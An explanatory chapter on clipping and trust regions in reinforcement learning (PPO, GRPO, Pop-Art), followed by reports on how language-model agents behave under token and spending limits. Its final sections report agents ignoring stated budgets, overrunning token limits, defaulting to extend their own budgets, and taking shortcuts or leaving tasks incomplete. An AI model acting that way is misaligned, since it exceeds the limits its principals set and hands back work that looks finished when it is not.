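Penalising cut-off runs encourages guessing, because if a missing answer scores the same as a wrong one, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. This is harmless on a mathematics test, but a principal may prefer no answer to a wrong one. In that case, the trainer could let the model decline a question before the limit and reward it for doing so. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer or a cut-off run earns 0, and declining earns 0.3, the model does best to answer only when its chance of being right is above 30%. It can also decline after a few hundred tokens, without using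 the rest of its budget.

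## Clipped objectives and trust regions in reinforcement learning

After a run is scored, the trainer can still limit how much the score affects the agent. Two different methods are called clipping. Reward clipping keeps each reward within fixed limits, which changes which results the agent prefers. Ratio clipping is meant to limit how far one round of training moves the agent's action probabilities, without changing the rewards.

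For example, suppose an action has a 90% chance of earning 1 and a 10% chance of losing 100. Its average reward is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, so an agent that can earn zero by doing nothing should avoid it. If the trainer limits rewards to between −1 and 1, the loss counts as −1 and the average becomes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the agent now takes the action whenever it can. Like the score floor in the section on limited liability, the lower limit gives the agent a free put, here worth an average of 9.9 points each time it takes the action. Under ratio clipping, the loss still counts as −100.

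### Reward clipping in game-playing agents

Reward clipping became common through work on Atari video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used the same network and settings to learn seven games whose scores differ greatly in scale. During training, every positive reward became 1 and every negative reward became −1, which made it easier to use one learning rate for all the games. According to the paper, this could hurt performance because the agent couldn't distinguish large rewards from small ones.

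Mnih and colleagues kept reward clipping in DQN, their 2015 agent. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) listed it among the standard wrappers for Atari, along with one that ended the training episode whenever the agent lost a life. When a mistake loses a life instead of points, ending the episode cuts off the agent's future reward, so the agent still has a reason to be cautious even with clipping.

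Clipping rewards removes the difference between small and large gains. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and a cherry 100 (*Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019), and a ghost can be worth 1,600. A clipped agent earns 1 for each of them, so it learns to score often rather than to get a high score.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) introduces an alternative called Pop-Art. It subtracts a running average from the network's training targets and divides the result by a running standard deviation. Whenever the scale changes, it adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions stay the same. This keeps the targets at a manageable scale without changing which gamble has the higher average reward.

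Unlike the clipped agent, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. Across 57 games, it did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32, and the median difference was only 0.4%. It did worse in Time Pilot, where it learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and advanced it to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to a short horizon, since both agents considered rewards only about a dozen seconds ahead. The clipped reward suited that horizon better, although it represented the game's scoring less accurately.

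Removing the clipping alone would not have worked, because the typical size of a training update then varied between games by a factor of more than a million, and no single learning rate suits such a wide range. The factor was almost 10,000 with clipping and less than 100 with Pop-Art.

Another alternative is to compress large values instead of cutting them off. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, trained agents on values transformed by

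*h*(*z*) = sign(*z*)(√(|*z*| + 1) − 1) + ε*z*,

where ε is a small constant. Together with human demonstrations and a longer horizon, this produced an agent that beat the average human on 40 of 42 games. By 2021, compression had become the main way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

Compression weakens the incentive to ignore large losses but doesn't remove it. Without the ε term, the gamble at the start of this section averages about −0.5 after compression, so the agent correctly refuses it. But a gamble with a 99% chance of earning 1 and a 1% chance of losing 120 has a true average of −0.21 and a compressed average of +0.31. The agent accepts this gamble because the square root shrinks the large loss much more than the small gains.

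Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that reward clipping "radically changes the agent objective". They replaced it with Pop-Art and also replaced several other hand-tuned parts of an Atari agent. The new agent remained competitive on Atari. On 28 simulated control tasks, without further tuning, it did much better than the agent with the Atari settings. The experiment doesn't show how much of that improvement came from removing reward clipping.

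### Advantage and the trust region

Ratio clipping deals with a different problem, which is that experience goes out of date as the agent learns from it. Training usually starts from an action's advantage, which is how much more reward the agent expects after that action than from its usual behavior in the same situation. GRPO, the method from the previous section, estimates the reward from usual behavior by averaging the rewards of a group of responses.

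The old policy collected the data, so the advantages describe situations that the old policy reached. A very different new policy may reach other situations, where those estimates are a poor guide. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on how wrong the estimate can be:

true performance ≥ estimated performance − *C* × *D*.

Here *D* is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies across all situations. KL divergence is the average of ln(old probability/new probability), weighted by the old probabilities. If a policy moves from choosing two actions equally often to choosing them 60% and 40% of the time, the divergence is about 0.02. The constant *C* is 4*a*γ/(1 − γ)², where *a* is the largest advantage in absolute value and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies rewards once for each step of delay.

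This guarantee is too conservative to use directly. If *a* is 1 and γ is 0.99, *C* is 39,600, and the small move to 60% and 40% would need an estimated gain of about 800 to guarantee an improvement. In practice, TRPO maximises estimated performance while keeping the average KL divergence below a chosen limit. The policies within that limit form the trust region.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) shows that limiting how far a policy can change in one update also bounds how much its expected performance can fall. In that sense, a trust region caps losses, but only those caused by a bad training step. An agent that already loses $100 on every job can keep doing so without leaving its trust region.

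### The PPO formula

TRPO needs complicated calculations at each update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced as a simpler replacement, uses the probability ratio

*r* = new probability of the action/old probability of the action.

The ratio starts at 1. If training raises an action's probability from 10% to 13%, the ratio becomes 1.3. For each action in the batch, PPO maximises

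min(*rA*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*),

where *A* is the advantage and clip replaces any ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped value | Clipped value | PPO uses the smaller | Effect of this sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the action's probability |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
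| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the action's probability |

In the second and third rows, training has moved the probability in the right direction by more than the limit. A small change in the ratio no longer changes the value PPO uses, so the gradient, which gives the direction of the update, is zero. In the first and fourth rows, the probability has moved in the wrong direction, and the gradient still pushes it back.

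Taking the smaller value preserves that correction. Without this step, the gradient would vanish outside the limits even after a move in the wrong direction. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tested the version without it in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found it performed extremely badly.

Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with other objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a penalty on KL divergence averaged 0.74. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because one robot performed much worse after training than before.

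### What happens to a large loss

PPO removes the incentive to move the policy beyond a set limit, but it doesn't cap the agent's losses. An action with an advantage of −100 produces a gradient 100 times as large as it would with an advantage of −1. With a clipping parameter of 0.2, both gradients disappear once the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one falls below 0.8.

The agent can keep learning from the loss in later batches, because each new batch starts with the ratio at 1. If every batch lowers a harmful action's probability by a fifth, the probability takes 18 batches to fall from 50% to below 1%, and the principal bears the harm done in the meantime.

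GRPO can also hide the size of a loss because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses take the gamble from the start of this section, which has an expected value of −9.1, and the other four choose a safe option that earns zero. There is a 66% chance that all four gambles win, and each then gets an advantage of +1. If exactly one of them loses 100, the standard deviation is about 33, and the average advantage of the four gambles is only −0.36. Over all possible outcomes, the gamble's average advantage is about +0.5, so training makes the agent more likely to take it.

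A loss of 10,000 would give almost the same result, because the standard deviation grows with the loss. If the trainer subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as in the definition of GRPO in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), the gamble's average advantage is −4.55 and training discourages it. When rewards can include rare large losses, whether the trainer divides by the standard deviation may matter far more than the limits on the ratio.

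A variant called dual-clip PPO does put a floor under one kind of loss, though only in the training objective. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed it at Tencent for the video game *Honor of Kings*. Their system trained on games played by many versions of the agent, some quite different from the current one. If an action had a probability of 0.1% in an older version and has 10% now, its ratio is 100. With an advantage of −1, standard PPO gives it a value of −100, and a few such samples can dominate an update. When the advantage is negative, dual-clip PPO uses

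max(min(*rA*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*), *cA*),

where *c* is a constant greater than 1. If *c* is 3, the sample's value can't fall below −3.

The floor is a multiple of the advantage, so an action with an advantage of −100 can still contribute −300 to the objective. The agent therefore still learns more from a larger loss. The drawback is that once a bad action has become more than three times as likely as before, this sample no longer pushes its probability down, and the trainer depends on other samples or newer games to correct it.

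### Whether clipping enforces a trust region

Schulman and colleagues wrote only that clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio outside the limits. Later papers often make stronger claims. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, for instance, describes clipping as enforcing a trust region for each token, but the evidence is against this.

Wang and colleagues found ratios above 4 on almost all their benchmark tasks, although the upper limit was 1.2. This happens mainly because all the actions share one network. When an action's ratio passes the limit, its own gradient becomes zero, but the gradients of other samples still change the network and can push the ratio further out. Momentum, which carries earlier updates forward, can do the same. The conditions for such a push held in 25% to 45% of more than a million samples, depending on the task.

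Clipping has no effect on the first step after collecting a batch, because every ratio is still 1. If the learning rate is too high, that step can push some ratios far past the clipping limits. When a ratio passes its limit in the direction the advantage favored, that sample's gradient becomes zero, so the sample does nothing to bring the ratio back. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) argues that this is why PPO needs extra safeguards, such as adaptive learning rates or stopping an update early.

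Even if the ratios of all the sampled actions stayed within the limits, the policy could change a great deal. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the agent tries only the first. If the new probabilities are 50%, 49.99% and 0.01%, the first action's ratio is still 1, but the KL divergence is about 1.8. That is roughly 90 times the divergence of the earlier move from an even split to 60% and 40%. Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence in such cases has no upper limit.

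*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) gives a more favorable result for cases where the ratios of all actions stay within bounds. The total variation distance between the policies, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, is then bounded too. With ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, that distance is at most 0.1. Bounded ratios would therefore enforce a trust region, but PPO checks only the actions it sampled and doesn't reliably keep even those within the limits.

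Wang and colleagues change PPO's objective in two ways. The new objective penalises a policy for moving too far, instead of just removing the incentive to move further, and it measures that movement by KL divergence instead of the probability ratio. They report better performance and faster learning than PPO on several benchmarks.

### How the two limits affect exploration

The upper and lower limits have opposite effects on how much a language model explores. The usual measure of variety is entropy, the average of −ln(probability) over the possible next tokens. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33. Entropy often collapses during training on reasoning problems, so the model keeps producing nearly the same response.

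*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this collapse to clipping. The upper limit stops training from making successful tokens more likely, which lowers entropy compared with an unclipped update. The lower limit raises entropy because it stops training from making unsuccessful tokens less likely.

This happens because a language model usually gives most of the probability to one token. A token with a 90% probability can never reach a ratio of 1.2, since its probability would have to be 108%. It would reach the lower limit only after falling to 72%. The tokens that hit either limit are therefore mostly unlikely ones. If a token starts at 5%, the upper limit removes the incentive to raise its probability above 6%, however well it worked. If it fails, the lower limit removes the incentive to reduce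 its probability below 4%, which leaves some chance of trying it again.

Park and colleagues isolate this effect by making the rewards random, so that they contain no information about which tokens are good. For one of the two simplified training rules they analyse, the change in entropy is then proportional to

*p*(*S*₁ − *H*) − *q*(*S*₂ − *H*).

*H* is the current entropy. *p* is the total probability of tokens below the lower limit, and *S*₁ is their average −ln(probability). *q* and *S*₂ are the same quantities for tokens above the upper limit. Unlikely tokens have a higher −ln(probability) than average, so both brackets are positive and the two limits have opposite effects. If all tokens were equally likely, both brackets would be zero.

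The proofs assume a dominant token at each position, and they cover simplified models after a single small update. Measurements suggest that the dominant-token assumption is often reasonable. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answering school mathematics questions, one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. On the same kind of question, the share of such positions was 91% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 66% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

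Experiments with random rewards support the theory. When the two limits were equally far from 1, the upper limit had the stronger effect and entropy fell. This happened in Qwen and Llama models with limits of 0.8 and 1.2, and in an OLMo model with limits of 0.9 and 1.1. Loosening the upper limit or tightening the lower one raised entropy. But entropy stayed almost constant when Park and colleagues started from a Qwen network with random weights, which gives all tokens similar probabilities.

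Earlier work had found that random rewards could improve Qwen models' mathematics scores, with little or no benefit for Llama and OLMo. Park and colleagues suggest that such training mainly reduces entropy, which makes a model favor what it already tends to write. Lower entropy can't fully explain the higher scores, because entropy also fell in the model families that didn't improve.

A more direct test used real rewards and AdamW, a commonly used optimiser. The researchers made identical copies of a model partway through an update and gave each copy one more step with neither limit, one limit or both. Averaged over 18 comparisons, the lower limit raised entropy by about 0.0005 or 0.0006, depending on whether the upper limit was also active. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015, whether or not the lower limit was active. These changes are tiny, but training repeats such steps many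 times.

The effect on problem-solving is less certain. Park and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model three times under each of three settings and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Limits on the ratio | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| Upper limit only | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| Lower limit only | 58.5% | 38.2% |

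Removing the upper limit helped the model find more solutions across many attempts but did not make a typical attempt more accurate. The five-point gain is fairly large compared with the variation between runs, though each setting had only three runs. Removing the lower limit seemed to do some harm, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

In another test with 15 combinations of limits, tightening the lower limit to 0.9 made entropy explode whatever the upper limit, while setting it to 0.85 did not. Higher entropy went with more problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, but had no clear relationship with average accuracy.

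### Looser limits for unlikely actions

*DAPO*, the training system from the previous section, raised only the upper limit and reported that this reduced entropy collapse. The difference compounds over batches. A token that starts at 1% and reaches the limit in every batch has a probability of about 6% after ten batches with a limit of 1.2, and about 12% with a limit of 1.28.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tokens that an upper limit of 1.28 still blocked most often in successful responses after 50 steps of GRPO training. They include "Wait", "Instead" and "If", which can begin a new line of reasoning, but also "the", digits and punctuation, so the limit doesn't act only on important decisions.

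The idea of giving unlikely actions wider limits is older than *DAPO*. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) argued that PPO's constant limits harm exploration, and it used a limit on KL divergence to calculate a separate range for each action. *BandPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, setting each token's limits according to its probability. If the trainer allowed a token's probability to change by up to five percentage points, a token at 1% could rise to 6%, a ratio of 6, while one at 50% could rise only to 55%, a ratio of 1.1.

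*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method called DPPO, which tests how much the whole distribution over next tokens has changed instead of using the ratio. The two tests can give very different results. If a token's probability rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, its ratio is 100, but the distribution has hardly changed. If another token's probability falls from 99% to 80%, its ratio of 0.81 is within PPO's limits, although 19 percentage points of probability have moved to other tokens. The paper criticises DPPO for still applying the same threshold at every position in a response.

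Small changes at many positions can also compound. If every token in a 100-token passage becomes 1% more likely, the whole passage becomes about 2.7 times as likely, even though no single ratio exceeds 1.01. *EPIC* (2026) therefore bases clipping of each token on everything in the response up to that point. It also limits large ratios when the advantage is negative, as dual-clip PPO does.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) excludes the entire response from the update if any token violates the trust region. It argues that excluding only the violating tokens leaves the two policies as far apart as before, so improvement still isn't guaranteed.

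Excluding whole responses could affect long ones much more than short ones. If each token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation, training would lose about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token ones. The model would then learn less from its longest attempts, whether they succeeded or failed, as it does when trainers omit cut-off runs.

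## How language-model agents behave under spending and token limits

A prompt can describe a cap to a language model that never trained under one. The model might then calculate its best response, imitate how people in its training text behave when money runs short, make a mistake, or ignore the cap. The theory in the earlier sections predicts behavior only in the first case. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models seem to have done all four, depending on the task and the wording of the prompt.

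### Can a model find the incentive?

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* describes an informal test of language models on three-round and ten-round versions of the coin game from the section on ruin. The test used three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and two models without reasoning training (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash). An agent that starts with $1 and doesn't pay its debts should open with the gold coin in the three-round game and the silver coin in the ten-round game.

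All five models chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the reasoning models chose gold and the other two chose silver. When the prompt told the reasoning models to answer fast and not spend time thinking, they also chose silver. The paper prints one answer per model for each prompt and doesn't claim statistical significance.

Two of the answers to the three-round problem contain the right calculation. o3 valued an opening gold flip at $6.88 and an opening silver flip at $6.50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked backward through the rounds to the same figures. Claude also chose gold, but it put its balance after a loss at −$9 and never calculated what the cap was worth. The reason it gave was that a win would leave it with a larger bankroll for the remaining rounds.

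The ten-round answers are weaker evidence, because silver has the higher true average in every round and a model can choose it without taking the cap into account. Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently did so. It counted a lost gold flip as a $10 loss, although the agent has only $1 to lose, and so calculated that opening with gold was worth $4.50 instead of $9. Silver is worth $10, so the mistake didn't affect the choice. In the three-round game, the same accounting would have put gold at $1 and silver at $3, and Gemini would have chosen silver.

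The prompt also doesn't specify who pays the debt if a player loses more than they have. Under its rules, a loss means paying $10, and play stops when the money runs out. Both non-reasoning models wrote that a loss would leave them at −$9. Silver is the right choice in both games for a player who really owes that money, so these models may have interpreted the rules differently than the researchers intended. Still, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the free put option from a short description of the rules, without being trained under the cap.

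### Bet limits in a losing game

The coin game rewards gambling because somebody else covers the debt. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested six models in games where nobody does. The player starts with $100, can bet only what it has, and loses about 10% of each stake on average, so it ends with the most money on average by stopping immediately. The models, from 2024 and 2025, were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two small OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini) and two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

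In each round of one of the games, the model either leaves with its money or invests in one of three gambles. In the version for Llama and Gemma, the least risky gamble returns 1.8 times the stake half the time, and the riskiest returns nine times the stake 10% of the time. When the rules fixed the size of every investment, the share of games ending in bankruptcy rose from 5.8% with $10 investments to 46.5% with $70 investments. Each bankruptcy rate is based on 1,200 games.

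Much of that difference follows from the size of the bets. At $10 a round, going broke takes at least ten losses, while losing a single $70 investment takes most of the money. The smaller stakes gave the models more time to leave, and many did. For a player who never leaves a losing game, small stakes mainly delay going broke, as with the roulette bettor in the section on Kelly betting.

The other main game is a slot machine that pays three times the stake 30% of the time. Each model played 1,600 games with a fixed stake of $10 and 1,600 in which it chose any stake from $5 to $100. With the fixed stake, no model went bankrupt in more than about 3% of games. With free choice, the bankruptcy rate ranged from 5% for Gemma to 72% for Llama. Llama lost an average of $60 a game, so the games in which it avoided bankruptcy must have ended with about $146 on average.

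That comparison changes two things, because free choice also raised the largest possible bet from $10 to $100. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a control with the same maximum bet in both versions. In one version the model had to bet the maximum in every round it played, and in the other it could bet any amount up to the maximum. They tested three models at four maximums, with 50 games per combination. These are the results with a $70 maximum.

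| Model | Bankrupt when every stake is $70 | Bankrupt when free to stake less | Average stake when free to stake less |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 40% | $20.80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2% | 56% | $26.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 62% | $47.90 |

The three models went bankrupt more often when they could choose their bet size, even though they used that freedom to make smaller bets. Extra options can't hurt a player who chooses well, since the player can ignore them. On average, free choice raised the bankruptcy rate by 7 percentage points with a $10 maximum, 37 with $30, 22 with $50 and 45 with $70.

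Part of the gap arises because some models are less willing to play when the compulsory stake is large. GPT-4o-mini bet in only 36% of the games with a compulsory $70 stake, but in every game where it could choose its stake. This can't explain Gemini's result, because Gemini bet in every game under both rules. However, Gemini staked more in total when it could choose, $282 a game compared with $188, so Lee and colleagues also compared games at equal total stakes. By the time Gemini had staked $100, it had gone bankrupt in 12% of the compulsory-stake games and 26% of the free-choice ones. The researchers chose these comparison points after the runs, and the smaller gaps are uncertain because each group had only 50 games.

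The prompt also matters a great deal. The control used a long prompt that included the payout, the odds and instructions to set a target, maximise reward and consider that there might be a hidden pattern. With a bare prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule, whatever the maximum.

The researchers gave Llama one extra freedom at a time to find out which one caused the harm. Each row covers 100 games, except the second, which covers 200. The last column is the average stake multiplied by the average number of rounds.

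| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after the first loss | Average stake | Average rounds | Total staked per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every stake is $70 | 2% | 18% | $67.80 | 1.0 | about $70 |
| Llama picks one stake up to $70 and keeps it | 5% | 45% | $36.60 | 1.9 | about $70 |
| Llama picks a new stake each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | $30.90 | 15.9 | about $490 |
| The same, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | $31.10 | 15.1 | about $470 |

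When Llama could choose its stake once, it bet about half as much per round but played twice as many rounds, so the total amount bet stayed about the same. When it could change the stake after each result, the total was seven times as large. At an average loss of 10%, that raises the expected loss from about $7 a game to $49. Raising the limit from $70 to $100 made no clear difference. Llama went broke by continuing to bet after losses, which a limit on the size of each bet doesn't prevent.

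Models also tended to raise their stakes after losing. When the six models chose their own stakes, the share of the balance they bet rose by an average of 58% after a single loss. Some of that rise is automatic, because a loss shrinks the balance. A player who loses $20 of $100 and bets $20 again goes from staking 20% of the balance to 25%. The average also counts any fall in the share as zero, which inflates it. But a 58% rise in this example would mean a second bet of about $25, so the models do seem to have increased their bets somewhat.

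The effect varies by game. In the investment game, letting agents choose the amount mostly made games longer and did not sharply raise the bankruptcy rate.

### Why did the models keep betting?

Limited liability can't explain these bankruptcies, because the player can't bet more than its balance. A model that correctly maximized its expected balance would never have bet.

A self-imposed target could give a calculating model a reason to play at bad odds, because bold bets make sense if only reaching the target counts, as the section on Kelly betting explained. In the investment game, prompts that told the model to set its own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while an instruction to maximise the reward made no difference. But a player pursuing a fixed target should stop on reaching it and prefer a few large bets. With the target-setting prompts, the models raised an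 explicitly stated target in 25% to 37% of games. On the slot machine, most models made many fairly small bets.

Miscalculation explains more of the bankruptcies. A slot machine with a 30% chance of winning and a threefold payout loses money on average, but among prompts with the same number of added instructions, including both facts lowered the bankruptcy rate by only 5 to 8 percentage points. Stating the conclusion worked much better. Lee and colleagues told models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best, then let them choose stakes up to $70. Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2%, Gemma's from 15% to zero and Llama's from 82% to 47%, with 100 games in each condition. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this test, with or without the instruction. Gemini and Gemma had probably failed to work out from the numbers that the game loses money. Llama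 still went bankrupt in nearly half its games after being told, so something else must also have led it to keep playing.

The reason could be that the models imitate human gamblers. They often wrote that they needed to recover their losses, or that several losses in a row suggested a cold streak. In five of the six models, talk of winning back losses was more common when the model chose its own stakes. These results are counts of keywords in the models' explanations, which may not give the real reasons for their bets.

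A more direct test put a sample game in the prompt, with either a cautious player or one who kept raising the stakes. In the three models reached through an API, this clearly changed the bankruptcy rate in only one of six comparisons. When Gemini could choose its stakes, it went broke in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the reckless one. Both examples overstated the player's balance after a win, and the larger error in the reckless one may account for some of that gap. The test is good evidence that most of these models weren't simply copying an example. It can't rule out habits that a model picked up from human writing during training, because those would affect its play after either example.

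Lee and colleagues also used Gemma's and Llama's internal activity just before a slot-machine bet to predict how boldly each model would bet. After allowing for the balance and the round number, they could predict 17% of the variation in boldness in Gemma and 11% in Llama. Adding the predictive pattern to a model's activity did not change its bets, so a signal that predicts risky bets need not cause them. They then computed a second pattern, the average difference between the activity before bold bets and before cautious ones. Adding this pattern raised the share of the balance that the model bet, and removing it lowered the share by 4 points in Gemma and 5 in Llama. This second pattern's effect on betting could still come from imitation, miscalculation or something else.

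### Do agents keep track of their budgets?

An agent under a token limit can fail a task without gambling if it misjudges how many tokens the remaining work needs. Lin and colleagues' test of five agents' estimates, discussed in the section on exploration, covered box-pushing puzzles, information searches, software repairs and warehouse management. In all 20 combinations of agent and task, the agent underestimated the resources it still needed more often than it overestimated them.

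The agents were also slow to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, after using 60% of the budget, they still predicted that success was possible more than 70% of the time. Their forecasts turned sharply pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

Even these late warnings could save money. Ending each run as soon as the agent judged the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some warnings were wrong. If half of all runs fail and every run costs about the same, the saving is 14% to 32% of the total bill. The saving was largest for GPT-5.2 Instant, which gave false warnings at 6.6% of the checks on runs that went on to succeed, and smallest for Claude Opus 4.7, which gave them at 2.2% of such checks.

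These figures come from replays. The agents first worked without a budget, and the researchers then showed them the record of each run and asked for estimates at every step. The experiment measures how well an agent can forecast its spending, but not whether a real limit would change the agent's behavior.

In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) imposed a real limit on ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. Each agent had to process between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, such as product listings, using at most 5 million tokens and ten hours. Asking the model about every item would have taken far more tokens than that, so the agent had to write a program or train a small model to do the work. It could check its remaining tokens at any time, and it was warned in its instructions that the run would end at the limit.

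Of the 60 runs, 21 hit the token limit, eight of them before delivering the required answers. GPT 5.6 Sol accounted for four of the eight. In one run it noted that it should watch the budget, then launched a script that made thousands of paid calls and ran out of tokens soon afterwards. Agents had no incentive to overrun, because a missing answer scored no higher than an uninformative one, so these failures look like poor budgeting.

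Some agents made the opposite mistake of stopping too early. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read the first 49 lines of the input file and overlooked a warning that there were more. It answered those 49 items out of millions and finished with almost 4.95 million tokens left.

Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 runs with the budget still stated but the forced stop switched off. Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.71 to 0.93. On that task, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. GPT 5.6 Sol's score for extracting product details rose from 0.18 to 0.39. But 47 of the 60 runs still fell clearly short of the same model's score when it answered items one at a time, compared with 48 before. Most of the weak results therefore had causes other than the forced stop, although it badly damaged a few runs.

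Larger budgets also rarely led GPT-5.4 to buy a tool it needed in *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark sets a price for each action, such as 18 units for a search of local documents and 260 for a deep-research tool, and counts a run that goes over budget as a failure. On 115 questions that required deep research, the whole job cost about 322 units. GPT-5.4 bought deep research in none of the runs with a budget of 202 units, in one with 370 and in three with 644, although the two larger budgets were enough for the whole job. In most of the runs, it used no tools.

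On another 72 questions, which needed only a cheap search, all three models tested spent more as the budget grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro bought deep research on 1.4% of these questions when its budget was 90 or 240 units and on 19.4% when it was 480. Each model tried each question only once at each budget, so small differences could be due to chance.

Low spending doesn't necessarily mean good budgeting either. In the benchmark's main test, GPT-5.4 spent the least of the three models, but it completed only 3.9% of the 304 tasks correctly and within budget. Wu and colleagues attribute its low costs largely to stopping or answering too early.

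### When the agent decides on its own budget

GPT-5.4 also ignored a token counter placed directly in its prompt. In Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, the model fixed real software bugs with an initial budget of 50,000 tokens. The prompt showed the tokens used and remaining, and warned that overspending would end the run with the work unsubmitted. In over 14,000 messages from several families of model, no agent mentioned the budget, and neither spending nor success rates changed meaningfully. Telling agents that they would lose points for using more tokens made no difference. They also had a tool for requesting more budget and never used it in over 5,000 turns. (Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so it has a commercial interest in the result.)

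The agent then had to choose, at the limit, between extending its budget and ending the run. It chose to extend 97% of the time when that was the default and 79% of the time when both options were presented neutrally. Extending makes sense for an agent that is told to finish the task and doesn't pay for the tokens. But that incentive was the same under both wordings, so it can't explain the 18-point difference.

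In a further test, a separate model decided whether to give a stalled run more tokens. It earned 1 point for extending a run that went on to succeed, nothing for extending one that failed, and half a point for refusing, so it should extend whenever the chance of success was above 50%. Six models each judged 100 stalled runs, half of which would have succeeded with more tokens. Given a summary of the code and tests so far, they chose correctly between 49% and 67% of the time. When the prompt also gave the probability of success for the specific task, all six were right every time. Their errors therefore came from estimating the probability, not from the expected-value calculation.

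Ramp's figures don't support its claims that optimism caused most of the errors and that four of the six models approved almost every extension. GPT-5.4, for example, approved extensions for 58% of the runs that would succeed and 60% of those that would fail, which looks more like guessing. When the prompt included a wrong recommendation from a colleague, the models' accuracy fell to between 6% and 52%.

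### Hurrying when a limit seems near

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its window was nearly full, even if it had plenty of room. Cognition's engineers called this "context anxiety".

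Reminders at the start of the prompt did not fully solve the problem, so the engineers added more at the end. Switching to a version of the model with a 1-million-token window but capping use at 200,000 tokens worked well. The model then behaved normally, apparently because its estimate of the remaining room was much higher.

Cognition gives no measurements of the shortcuts, so it isn't clear how common they were or how much the remedy helped. But the remedy changed the model's estimate of its token limit without giving it more tokens to use, so if the account is right, that estimate caused the shortcuts.

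Such behavior could be a sensible response to a wrong estimate of the remaining tokens. If unfinished work is worth nothing, an agent that is about to run out of tokens should finish quickly, even if the result is worse. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. If it has 60,000 left but estimates 5,000, hurrying is the right choice given that estimate. The agents in the study by Lin and colleagues instead underestimated how many tokens they needed, which encourages an agent to carry on too long.

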